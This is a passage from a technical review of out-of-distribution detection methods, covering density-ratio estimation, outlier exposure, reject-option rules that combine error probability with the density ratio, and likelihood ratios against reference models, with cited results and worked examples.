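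The study also reports that its discriminator scored 98.2% on house numbers, against 75.8% for outlier exposure, but the lower figure comes from a generative model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained with outliers. Their classifier trained with outliers, which is the standard form of outlier exposure, reached 98.4% on the same pair of datasets, about the same as the discriminator.

### Samples that are too easy to separate

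A discriminator, such as the network that separates photographs from static, can classify its training examples almost perfectly and still estimate the density ratio badly. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) calls the gap between two distributions that hardly overlap a density chasm. In its one-dimensional test, the sample size had to grow exponentially to reduce the error linearly.

*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates the difficulty using two normal distributions, N(−m, 1) and N(m, 1), whose log-ratio is the straight line 2mx. If m is large, finite samples from the two distributions probably won't overlap. The discriminator can then always reduce its loss by making the line steeper, so the estimated slope grows without limit, although the true slope is 2m.

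In one dimension, this error does not affect detection, because every positive slope gives the same ranking. With images, many boundaries may separate the training samples perfectly but rank new inputs differently, and the loss barely distinguishes between them. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a difference in how software had resized the two sets of images could be enough to produce perfect training accuracy and no ability to detect other outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues saw a similar problem with text, and got better detectors after processing the proxies to look more like the known data.

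Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*, avoid the direct comparison. They connect the two distributions by a path of intermediate ones, p_t, which starts at one distribution when t = 0 and ends at the other when t = 1. The log-ratio of the endpoints is the sum of all the small changes along the path:

log p_1(x) − log p_0(x) = ∫ (∂/∂t) log p_t(x) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

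Neighbouring distributions on the path overlap heavily, so a network can learn the rate of change more easily than the whole ratio. Earlier methods of this kind had to run the network many times to add up the changes. Chen and colleagues write the rate as a weighted sum of fixed functions of t with known integrals, so they need to run the network only once.

With the 300,000 web images as proxies and CIFAR-10 as the known data, their method reached an overall AUROC of 89%, while ordinary discriminators stayed below 60%. On near outliers for CIFAR-100, it reached only 61%. Class ratio estimation achieved 85.9% and 98.2% with the same proxies, which is hard to reconcile with the poor results for ordinary discriminators. The earlier study used a larger network, noise and a mixed base, which may account for part of the difference. The formula for the optimal discriminator gives little indication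 of how well a trained one will work.

### Background classes and outlier exposure

A discriminator discards the class labels of the known data, which hold useful information about what the images or sentences mean. Outlier exposure uses labels and proxies together, and so does a background class, the usual name for a separate class for outliers. With K known classes, the loss for outlier exposure is

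L = E_in[−log p(y | x)] + λ E_out[−(1/K) Σ_c log p(c | x)]

E_in and E_out are again averages over the known data and the proxies. The second term pulls the predictions for proxies towards 1/K. The detector then uses the maximum softmax probability as before.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers in this way for ten passes through the training data, with λ = 0.5. FPR95, here the false-alarm rate when 95% of outliers are caught, fell from 34.9% to 9.5% with CIFAR-10 as the known data and from 62.7% to 38.5% with CIFAR-100. Exposure to Wikipedia sentences also helped a classifier of questions, whose false-alarm rate with 90% of outliers caught fell from 43.5% to 0.8%. The test outliers came from different datasets than the proxies, so the classifiers had learned to do more than recognise the proxies.

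The variety of the proxy outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-100 classifier trained with only CIFAR-10 images as outliers hardly improved, whereas 50,000 images from the web collection worked nearly as well as a much larger sample. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a background class, which worked less well. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found only small differences between the methods when they trained them in the same way, and their theory helps to explain why.

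### Three scores built from two quantities

For an input x, let s1 be p(in | x), the probability that x is in-distribution rather than a proxy outlier. Let m be max_c p(c | x, in), the largest class probability given that x is in-distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an optimal network trained with a background class or with outlier exposure combines s1 and m. The resulting scores are higher for in-distribution inputs, so a detector flags inputs with low scores.

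With a background class, the best prediction for a known class c is p(in | x) · p(c | x, in), and the background class receives the remaining 1 − p(in | x). A developer can score an input in two ways. One minus the background probability is s1, which has the same ranking as the density ratio for the proxies. The largest probability among the K known classes gives instead

s2 = s1 · m

Outlier exposure has no background class, but one can find its optimum by averaging the training targets. Take λ = 1, with the known data and the proxies weighted equally. An input at x then has its true label as target with probability s1 and the uniform distribution with probability 1 − s1. Cross-entropy is smallest when the prediction equals the average target:

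p(c | x) = s1 · p(c | x, in) + (1 − s1)/K

The largest of these probabilities is

s3 = s1 · m + (1 − s1)/K = s1 · (m − 1/K) + 1/K

Suppose there are ten classes. Input A is probably in-distribution, but the classifier cannot determine its class. Input B looks more like a proxy, but if it is in-distribution, its class is fairly clear.

| Input | s1 | m | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
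| B | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Both s1 and s2 rank A as more familiar than B, while s3 reverses the order. This happens because subtracting 1/K removes a third of A's class confidence but less than a sixth of B's.

If the proxies match the real outliers, s3 ranks A and B in the wrong order. The density ratio is 0.11 for A and 1.5 for B, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma a detector should flag B before A. s2 ranks this pair correctly, but only narrowly, and would get the order wrong if B's class confidence were 0.70. Neither s2 nor s3 is a function of the ratio alone, so neither is optimal in general.

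The rankings from s2 and s3 also depend on the weight λ. The ranking from s1 does not, because s1 equals 1/[1 + λ r(x)] for any λ. At λ = 0.5, which Hendrycks and colleagues use for images, s1 is 0.95 for A and 0.57 for B, but even s2 ranks B above A. At λ = 2, s1 is 0.82 for A and 0.25 for B, and s3 also ranks A above B. The choice of λ in training therefore determines how much the detector relies on the proxies rather than the classifier.

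Class confidence can help when the proxies differ from the real outliers. Suppose a real outlier looks nothing like any proxy, and the discriminator gives it an s1 of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for an ordinary image. Then s1 wrongly ranks the outlier as more familiar. If the class confidence m is 0.40 for the outlier and 0.95 for the ordinary image, s2 is 0.40 and 0.92, which corrects the ranking, and s3 gives almost the same values. An input scores high on s2 or s3 only if both its s1 and its class confidence are high. Using a background class on CIFAR-10, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that moving from s1 to s2 raised FPR95 from 0.05% to 1.65% on outliers from the proxy collection but lowered it from 72.0% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100.

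The protection fails if known inputs can be ambiguous. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin, with poker chips as proxies. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a photograph of that side has m = 1/K and s3 = 1/K, even if the object is certainly a coin. A poker chip has s1 = 0, so its s3 is also 1/K. Outlier exposure therefore cannot distinguish the two, even with perfect proxies and unlimited data. A background class can, because the coin has s1 = 1 and s2 = 1/K, while both scores are 0 for the chip. Partly for this reason, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 as the safest choice when little is known about the outliers.

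They also propose training a discriminator and a classifier together, with shared weights up to the final layer and separate outputs. This setup can learn s1 from unlabelled in-distribution data, which neither a background class nor outlier exposure allows directly.

*AOE* (2026) argues that uniform labels, used as targets for the proxies, suppress differences between predictions too much, and replaces them with a softened version of the model's own predictions. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) fits one subspace to the features of the known data and another to those of the proxies, and scores an input by how well each subspace reconstructs it. Like the density ratio, this score compares two descriptions of the same input, but it does not estimate the ratio.

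### Density ratios for single pixels

A self-driving car must detect which part of an image is unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* therefore trains a discriminator on the features of individual locations in driving scenes. It makes proxy outliers by cutting objects such as animals out of other photographs and pasting them at random into street scenes. The features come from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model whose weights stay fixed, and a small network classifies each feature vector as known or unknown.

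Pasted objects are imperfect stand-ins for real obstacles, and some known objects, such as bicycles, are rare in the training data. An ordinary discriminator can give confident answers in both situations. The method replaces its single probability with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of plausible probabilities. The network outputs two positive numbers, e_in and e_out, as evidence for each answer. Adding one to each gives the parameters of the distribution, and the outlier score is the ratio of its average probabilities:

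r̂(x) = (e_out + 1)/(e_in + 1)

The added ones matter only when there is little evidence:

| Evidence for known | Evidence for unknown | Ratio without the added ones | Ratio with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 50 | 45.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.5 |

Training rewards evidence for the correct answer and penalises evidence for the wrong one. So an input the network has learned little about gets a ratio near 1, between the ratios for clearly known and clearly unknown inputs.

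The published illustration of this idea is less convincing than the idea. It uses in-distribution data from N(−0.4, 1) and outliers from N(0.4, 1), and presents an ordinary discriminator's confidence far from the data as a fault. But the exact log-ratio of outlier density to in-distribution density is 0.8x, so with equal numbers of each, an input at 6 has a 99.2% chance of being an outlier. Lower confidence is useful there only if the developer doubts that the proxy outliers represent the real ones, as one should with pasted objects.

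The results on driving scenes are better evidence. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, with unknown pixels as the positive class. The ordinary discriminator has the same design and training data.

| Test set | Ordinary discriminator | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly Track | 7.74 | 5.82 |
| Obstacle Track | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Lost and Found | 6.63 | 1.20 |
| Road Anomaly | 5.90 | 4.81 |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1.23 | 0.49 |
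| Average | 4.41 | 2.50 |

The rate falls on every test set, and it falls most on Lost and Found, whose boxes and pallets differ considerably from the pasted objects. This fits the view that the method helps most when the proxies are poor.

The study also claims the lowest average false-positive rate of any leading method, but most rivals have results on only some of the five sets. UNO, which has results on four, has a listed average of 3.52%, but those four results average 2.40%, lower than the uncertainty-aware method's 2.83% on the same sets. UNO was trained on additional street scenes and more varied outliers, so the comparison does not show which method makes better use of the same data.

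## The case that the ratio answers the wrong question

All the methods described so far are meant to detect whether an input came from a different distribution. Critics object that common detectors measure something else, and that even with an exact density ratio, an operator would not know which predictions to trust.

### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training a network on known classes doesn't train it to recognize what distinguishes other things from those classes. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat if the airplane shares a feature with cats that distinguishes them from dogs. In one test, they trained a network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as outliers. The network had an accuracy of 95%, but its features for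 dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%. A smaller network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

To see how much information the features of ImageNet classifiers contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the features of known images from those of outliers. Even with outlier examples, which ordinary detectors lack, it made many errors on ImageNet-OOD, whose images show classes missing from ImageNet's usual 1,000. The error was still above 5% with the largest network tried, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any method that uses those features, which is too strong a claim because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

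The features that distinguish the outliers are hard to identify in advance. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but choosing those directions required access to the outliers. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and nature photographs.

Scores based on logits have the different fault of measuring uncertainty about which known label applies. A photograph of objects from two ImageNet classes is in-distribution, but its label is uncertain. These scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%, and they did no better than chance on striped textures. Across 14 networks and three outlier sets, the maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of outliers at the usual threshold, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy all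 accepted over 60%.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, prove that thresholding the softmax can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions when an unseen class appears. Suppose the true probabilities of cat, dog and airplane are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for one image and 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90 for another. A perfect classifier of cats and dogs leaves out the airplane and rescales the rest, so its top probabilities are 0.50 and 0.90. Thresholding would therefore reject the first image before the second, even though the second is nine times as likely to show an airplane.

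Li and colleagues say that a detector should ideally compute the probability that an input is an outlier, which they rewrite as p_out(x)/p_in(x) up to a constant. They object to common detectors rather than to the ratio itself, because those detectors do not estimate it and usually lack the data to do so. Their linear classifier is also a discriminator, so its output estimates the ratio of the feature densities.

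### More data, sample outliers and better densities

Li and colleagues argue that measuring uncertainty about the network's weights, for example by comparing several trained networks, does not solve the problem, because this uncertainty shrinks as known data accumulate while the outliers remain. In their test with a Bayesian final layer, detection got worse as the training set grew.

They also tried a separate class for outliers. They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and pictures of cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. The network classified bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. They conclude that an outlier class works only if its training examples represent the outliers the model will be given, a condition they consider unrealistic in many applications.

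In tests with CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improved detection of most kinds of new object, though not of handwritten digits. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on shifted images of the known classes, such as blurred or noisy ones. These images come from a different distribution, but an operator would usually want the classifier to label them correctly.

Better density models do not reliably solve the problem either. Li and colleagues take in-distribution inputs from N(0, 1) and outliers from N(2, 1), and score inputs by their density under a model N(μ, 1). The exact model, with μ = 0, ranks inputs by their distance from zero, with an AUROC of 85.5%. As μ goes to minus infinity, the model fits the in-distribution data worse, but its ranking approaches ranking by x itself. This is the optimal ranking, with an AUROC of 92.1%, because the log-ratio of outlier to in-distribution density is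 2x − 2. They found a similar pattern in the features of an ImageNet classifier, where using cruder and cruder versions of the fitted covariance lowered the likelihood of the in-distribution data but steadily raised the AUROC.

To score by typicality instead, one must choose which statistic should be typical. For a zero-mean Gaussian in many dimensions, the origin is highly atypical in its length but typical in the average of its entries.

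The objection to density is sound, but the ratio already answers it. A language task is a harder case for the ratio. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96.3% accurate on familiar material, and the four logit scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. Li and colleagues count these pairs as missed outliers. But the same three labels apply to them, so accepting a pair does harm only if BART labels it wrongly, which FPR95 does not measure.

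### Reducible error and the prediction loss

Paplhám and colleagues separate the two questions formally. For a chosen loss, which is the penalty for a prediction given the true label, they split a model's expected loss at x into two parts. The first is the loss that even the best possible predictor would incur, because the label is partly random. The second is the regret, the extra loss that a better model could avoid.

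The regret depends on the loss. Suppose an image's true label is cat with probability 0.9 and dog with probability 0.1, and a model gives cat a probability of 0.55. The model's regret is 0.29 under the log loss and 0.245 under the Brier loss, which measures squared differences between probabilities. Under the 0/1 loss, which counts only wrong labels, the regret is zero because the model still picks the likelier label. The density ratio is the same in all three cases, since it depends only on how often inputs like this occur in each distribution.

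A one-dimensional example shows how much the exact scores can differ. Paplhám and colleagues fit a regression to 50 points from a known curve on the interval from 0.01 to 1. The curve oscillates quickly at the left end, the labels are noisiest at the right end, and training data are scarce around 0.4. The outlier density is uniform over the interval, so the ratio is highest where training data are scarce. Each score flags the 20% of the interval where it is highest.

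They measure overlap by the Jaccard index, the size of the region both scores flag divided by the size of the region at least one flags. The index is 0.26 for expected loss and regret, at most 0.35 for regret and the ratio, and at most 0.01 for expected loss and the ratio. Two randomly chosen regions, each covering a fifth of the interval, would have an index of about 0.11. In this example, an operator who used the exact ratio to avoid large errors would do worse than one who declined inputs at random.

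The outliers in the example follow the same curve as the training data, so each has a correct answer, whereas a banking query that fits none of the chatbot's intents has no correct answer. Even the best predictor limited to those intents gets such a query wrong. Under the 0/1 loss, the regret is then zero even though every answer is an error, so regret alone would be a poor score for the chatbot too.

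### Fourteen methods ranked by different tasks

Paplhám and colleagues also compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty, using CIFAR-10 as the known data. About fifty people had labelled each test image, and the researchers used the share who chose each label as its true probability. For the detection task, they ranked the methods by AUROC. For the regret task, they accepted test images in order of increasing uncertainty under each method and measured the average regret among those accepted so far.

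The table ranks five methods, with 1 as the best. A deep ensemble compares five separately trained networks, and DDU uses the density of a network's features. The Laplace method puts a Gaussian distribution over the weights of the final layer. An evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, as in the driving detector. SWAG samples networks close to those reached late in training.

| Method | Near outliers | Far outliers | Regret, log loss | Regret, Brier loss | Regret, 0/1 loss |
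|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| DDU | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Laplace | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 2 |
| SWAG | 11 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Across all fourteen methods, the rank correlation between regret under the log loss and detection performance is 0.18 for near outliers and 0.04 for far ones. Even these correlations depend heavily on one method, NatPN, which ranks last on regret and on both kinds of detection. Without NatPN, the published ranks give correlations of −0.03 and −0.20. Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the weak correlations, because different runs of the same task ranked the methods similarly.

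The disagreement is weaker on photographs of faces, where the task is to estimate apparent age and the correlations were 0.64 for near outliers and 0.47 for far ones. The regret task also uses only familiar test images, so it does not show how well a method predicts errors on outliers. The benchmark is good evidence that skill at detection does not carry over to predicting avoidable errors, but it does not test the density ratio, because none of the fourteen methods estimates p_out.

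### A rule for errors and outliers together

Research on selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to answer, offers a way to address this objection. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) traces the field's oldest rule to work by Chow in 1970, which showed that a classifier should decline when its expected loss exceeds the penalty for declining. This rule covers only errors, but it can be extended to outliers by assigning them a penalty too.

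Let declining a known input cost c₁, answering an outlier cost c₂, and answering a known input wrongly cost c₃. Declining an outlier costs nothing. Write err(x) for the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong if x is in-distribution, and π for the share of outliers among all inputs. Up to a common factor, the expected costs at x are

answering: (1 − π) p_in(x) · c₃ err(x) + π p_out(x) · c₂

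declining: (1 − π) p_in(x) · c₁

Dividing both by (1 − π) p_in(x) shows that the classifier should decline when

c₃ err(x) + c₂ · (π/(1 − π)) · r(x) > c₁

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the same rule with weights that absorb π. If there is no penalty for answering an outlier, the rule reduces to Chow's, and if there is no penalty for wrong answers to known inputs, it reduces to a threshold on the density ratio. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the product of class confidence and p(in | x), which is also a special case. It is optimal if the penalties for a bad answer and for a refusal don't depend on whether the input is an outlier.

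Suppose a wrong answer to a supported query costs the bank £10, any answer to an unsupported one costs £20, and handing a supported query to a clerk costs £2. Handing over an unsupported query adds no cost, because it needs a clerk anyway. If there is one unsupported query for every ten supported ones, π/(1 − π) is 0.1, and the chatbot should hand over a query when 10 err(x) + 2 r(x) exceeds 2.

| Query | err(x) | r(x) | Sum | Decision |
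|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear request for a balance | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Answer |
| Fits two supported intents | 0.40 | 0.1 | 4.2 | Hand over |
| Resembles one intent but may be unsupported | 0.02 | 3.0 | 6.2 | Hand over |
| Slightly ambiguous and slightly unusual | 0.12 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Hand over |

With the same costs, Chow's rule hands over queries with an error probability above 0.2, and the ratio rule hands over those with a ratio above 1. Chow's rule would answer the third query, and the ratio rule would answer the second. Both would answer the fourth, because neither risk alone is large enough for a rule to hand it over.

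Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, avoid the need to know π. They require the classifier to accept at least a share t of known inputs, and minimise (1 − α) times the error rate among those accepted plus α times the share of outliers accepted. If the classifier accepts exactly the share t, accepting x adds

(1 − α) err(x) p_in(x)/t + α p_out(x)

and dividing by (1 − α) p_in(x)/t gives the score

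err(x) + [αt/(1 − α)] · r(x)

With α = 0.5 and t = 0.95, the ratio has a weight of 0.95. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that several formulations of this problem share one class of optimal strategies.

Franc and colleagues tested the rule on an ImageNet classifier. The table gives their combined objective with α = 0.5, as a percentage averaged over all values of t. Lower is better. SIRC is an earlier heuristic that multiplies a confidence term by an outlier term.

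| Outliers | Softmax alone | Ratio alone | SIRC | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.47 | 14.14 | 13.24 | 6.10 |
| NINCO | 13.59 | 14.04 | 10.94 | 8.05 |
| iNaturalist | 9.35 | 11.22 | 6.39 | 4.35 |
| Textures | 12.15 | 11.75 | 10.49 | 4.48 |
| OpenImage-O | 11.05 | 14.00 | 8.59 | 7.37 |

The gains are large, but the discriminator that estimated the ratio had ideal conditions, since it trained on outliers from the same collection as the test outliers. When both methods' settings were tuned on the test data, SIRC was marginally better than the sum on NINCO (6.61% against 6.67%).

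The scale of the estimate also matters, and a ratio that gives the better ranking on its own can be the worse one to add to an error probability. Franc and colleagues learned a second ratio from unlabelled data in which half the images were outliers. Used alone, it did worse than the first on all five sets, but its weighted sum with the error probability did better on four of them.

### What remains once the costs are named

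The rule addresses much of the objection by Paplhám and colleagues, since err(x) covers both avoidable and unavoidable mistakes. In practice, though, developers usually estimate err(x) as one minus the top softmax probability, which can miss gaps in what the classifier has learned.

The costs are hard to specify. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* points out that errors and refusals may have costs in different units, such as a patient's health and a doctor's time. Changing the figures can also change the decisions. If a wrong answer costs the bank £5 instead of £10, the chatbot should answer the fourth query. If there is only one unsupported query for every hundred supported ones, it should answer the third.

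The version by Franc and colleagues still depends on π if the operator assigns a penalty to each mistake. In the banking example, the ratio has a fifth of the weight of the error probability, which corresponds to α = 0.17 when t = 0.95. If unsupported queries became half as common, α would have to fall to about 0.10.

The objection is strongest for outliers that have a correct answer, such as the image captions or a blurred photograph of a cat. The rule applies the penalty c₂ to answering any outlier, even if the answer is right. Suppose instead that the classifier's answer at x is wrong with the same probability, err(x), whichever distribution x came from, and that the penalty for refusing is always c₁. The classifier should then refuse when err(x) exceeds c₁/c₃, which doesn't depend on the ratio. The ratio could still indicate that the estimate of err(x) is unreliable because the training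 data contained little like x, but this is a different task from detecting outliers, and a good outlier detector may do it badly.

For outliers with no correct answer, the rule should include the ratio, but the operator still has to estimate it. Franc and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can reliably learn the best combined rule from known data alone. Narasimhan and colleagues tried replacing the ratio with scores computed only from known data. On ImageNet, their better version outperformed every competing method on five of eight outlier sets, but did worse than the plain softmax probability on the other three.

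## Whether dividing by a reference model repairs likelihood scores

A detector that uses the density ratio, alone or with an error probability, has to estimate it. One way is to train two generative models and divide their likelihoods. The first estimates p_in, and the second, the reference model, is used in place of p_out. Researchers first tried this to correct models that assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs they were trained on, and it works well on that pair of datasets.

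Researchers disagree about why dividing by a reference model helps. The reference might help because it describes the outliers, as the Neyman–Pearson lemma requires. Or it might only share the first model's tendency to assign high likelihood to smooth, plain images, so that dividing cancels that tendency. A developer choosing a reference needs to know which explanation is right, because under the first the reference needs data that resemble the outliers, while under the second it may need no outlier data at all.

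### A reference trained on damaged data

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) started from a medical problem: a classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments will be given DNA from kinds that were unknown during its training. They trained a generative model on fragments of 250 letters from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on 60 classes discovered later. Its likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of letters that were G or C, which quite different bacteria can share. Similarly, the likelihood of clothing images rose with the share of black background pixels, which is large in images of handwritten digits.

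The repair takes a few steps. Make a copy of the training data and replace each letter or pixel value, with probability μ, by a random one. Train a second model with the same architecture on the damaged copy, if necessary with a penalty on large weights. Then score a new input by the log-ratio of the two likelihoods. Ren and colleagues put p_in on top, so their scores have the opposite sign to those here. Both models predict each letter or pixel x_d from the ones before it, x_<d, so the score is a sum over positions:

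log p_ref(x) − log p_in(x) = Σ_d [log p_ref(x_d | x_<d) − log p_in(x_d | x_<d)]

At a background pixel, both models predict black with near certainty, so the term almost vanishes. At the edge of a sleeve, the first model predicts the next pixel better than the reference, which was trained on images with corrupted shapes, so the term is negative. On a digit, the first model has no such advantage, and the total stays close to zero. This argument assumes that both models predict the background equally well and that the first concentrates its probability more sharply on everything else. If the training images are corrupted too little, the reference is nearly a copy of the first model, and if they are corrupted too much, it no longer learns the background.

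The table gives AUROC in per cent. The last column is for a discriminator trained to tell intact inputs from damaged ones.

| Known data | Outliers | Likelihood | Ratio | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 8.9 | 99.4 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 9.5 | 93.0 | 50.8 |
| Ten classes of bacteria | Classes discovered later | 62.6 | 75.5 | 63.5 |

In the proxy framework of Zhang and Wischik, this reference implies that outliers are familiar inputs with random errors, which house numbers do not resemble. The discriminator is trained directly on this assumption, and with unlimited data and the same rate of damage it would learn the same ratio as the two generative models. In practice it does little better than chance on images, probably because it learns to detect speckle, which house numbers lack. The success of the generative pair therefore has little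 to do with any resemblance between damaged photographs and the outliers.

The gain also depends on the settings. Ren and colleagues tuned μ and the weight penalty for the clothing model on a third dataset of letters in many typefaces. AUROC on the letters ranged from 35.8% to 79.8% across the settings they tried. They also tuned on lightly damaged clothing images instead of outliers. The setting chosen this way reached 95.8% on digits but scored 41.4% on the letters, which is worse than chance.

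The ratio also did poorly on near outliers. On the two later classes of bacteria genetically closest to known ones, it scored 53.5% and 51.4%, while an ensemble of 20 ordinary classifiers scored 86.6% and 80.7%.

### A reference that sees only small patches

A reference model can also be trained on undamaged data. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) train both models on the same intact images, but the reference predicts each pixel only from neighbours at most three pixels away. It can therefore learn textures and edges but not objects, and images sampled from it are locally consistent but have no clear meaning.

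Their measurements show the cancellation directly. The first two numeric columns give the average bits per dimension under each model (lower means more likely), and the last column gives their difference, log₂(p_ref/p_in) per dimension.

| Known data | Test images | Full model | Patch model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | −0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
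| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 3.33 | 3.35 | −0.02 |
| Clothing | Clothing | 2.78 | 2.89 | −0.11 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.50 | 1.49 | 0.01 |

The full model assigns much higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, but the patch model does too, by almost the same margin. The full model uses about 400 fewer bits than the patch model to encode a CIFAR-10 photograph (0.13 × 3,072), but almost the same number for a house number. After the division, the known images have the lowest average score in both groups.

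Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh interpret the ratio as the density of a "non-local" model. They assume that the full density is the product of a local and a non-local part, divided by a constant:

p_in(x) = p_local(x) · p_nonlocal(x) / Z

The equation assumes very little, since one can nearly always define p_nonlocal as whatever remains after dividing by p_local. The substantive claim is that this remainder describes objects. If the method is read as a claim about outliers, it assumes they are images with the textures of the known data but no coherent content.

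### A compressor as the reference

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trace the problem to image complexity. They averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks and found that a model of CIFAR-10 gave the images steadily higher likelihoods as they became simpler. Across a dozen collections, log-likelihood correlated with compressed file size at −0.90 or stronger.

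The reference is an ordinary lossless compressor such as PNG, which needs no training. The score is −log₂ p_in(x) − L(x), where L(x) is the compressed length of x in bits.

In an invented example, a photograph that takes 9,600 bits to encode under the model and 10,500 under the compressor scores −900. An image of a house number that takes 6,500 bits under the model and 6,300 under the compressor scores 200, so it looks more like an outlier even though its likelihood is higher. Using the compressor as the reference implies that outliers are images of any content, with plain ones far more common than intricate ones.

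The table gives AUROC in per cent with CIFAR-10 as the known data and FLIF, a newer image format, as the compressor.

| Outliers | Glow, likelihood | Glow, ratio | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| Faces | 62.1 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 |
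| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4 | 61.8 | 50.6 | 51.4 |

The last row shows a flaw in the test. CIFAR-10 test images are not outliers, so a sound comparison would give about 50%. But Serrà and colleagues took their in-distribution scores from the training images, which Glow apparently fits better than new ones. Some of Glow's apparent success on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from recognising its training images. PixelCNN++ has much less of this problem, and the compressor raises its result by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 but lowers it by 5.3 on TinyImageNet.

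The score depends on the choice of compressor, although Serrà and colleagues describe it as parameter-free. When clothing was the known data and digits were the outliers, Glow's AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000.

### The same data with a different architecture

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) give the most informative comparison of reference models in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*. They trained reference models on 80 Million Tiny Images, so the implied outliers are small web images of every kind. A suitable general collection existed for photographs of this size, though Montazeran and Köthe object that one is often unavailable in practice.

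The first experiments examined what drives the likelihood. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and the web images ranked images almost identically by likelihood, with correlations above 0.96. Another experiment blended pairs of images, taking the strength of each spatial frequency from one and its position from the other. A viewer recognises the object from the second image, but the blend's likelihood followed that of the first.

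They then paired each in-distribution model with several references and evaluated the pairs on proper test images. AUROC is in per cent, and the last two columns show results for networks trained on the web images.

| In-distribution model | Known data | Outliers | No reference | PNG | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 8.8 | 75.4 | 93.9 | 16.6 |
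| Glow | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 51.7 | 57.3 | 66.8 | 53.4 |
| Glow | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 74.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 12.6 | 82.3 | 94.8 | 94.4 |
| PixelCNN++ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.5 | 63.5 |

In the first row, both networks in the last two columns were trained on the same web images, but Glow works as a reference and PixelCNN++ fails badly. PixelCNN++ is the better density model, so if a reference helped by modeling outliers accurately, PixelCNN++ should have done at least as well as Glow.

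The failure makes sense because subtraction cancels only the errors that the two models share. According to Schirrmeister and colleagues, PixelCNN++ improves on Glow by a wide margin on CIFAR images and by less on house numbers. Using PixelCNN++ as the reference for a Glow model therefore raises the scores of CIFAR images, which makes the known data look like outliers. Swapping the two models lowers those scores instead, which does no harm. Two Glow models share most of their errors, so subtraction cancels most of them.

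The third row shows that dividing can worsen a score that already works. A model of house numbers detects CIFAR-10 images well by likelihood alone, and dividing by the compressor's likelihood makes detection much worse. Schirrmeister and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between a neural network and PNG. The outliers implied by the compressor explain it equally well, because the compressor treats plain images as likely outliers, and here the plain images are the known data.

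### A fine-tuned language model and its parent

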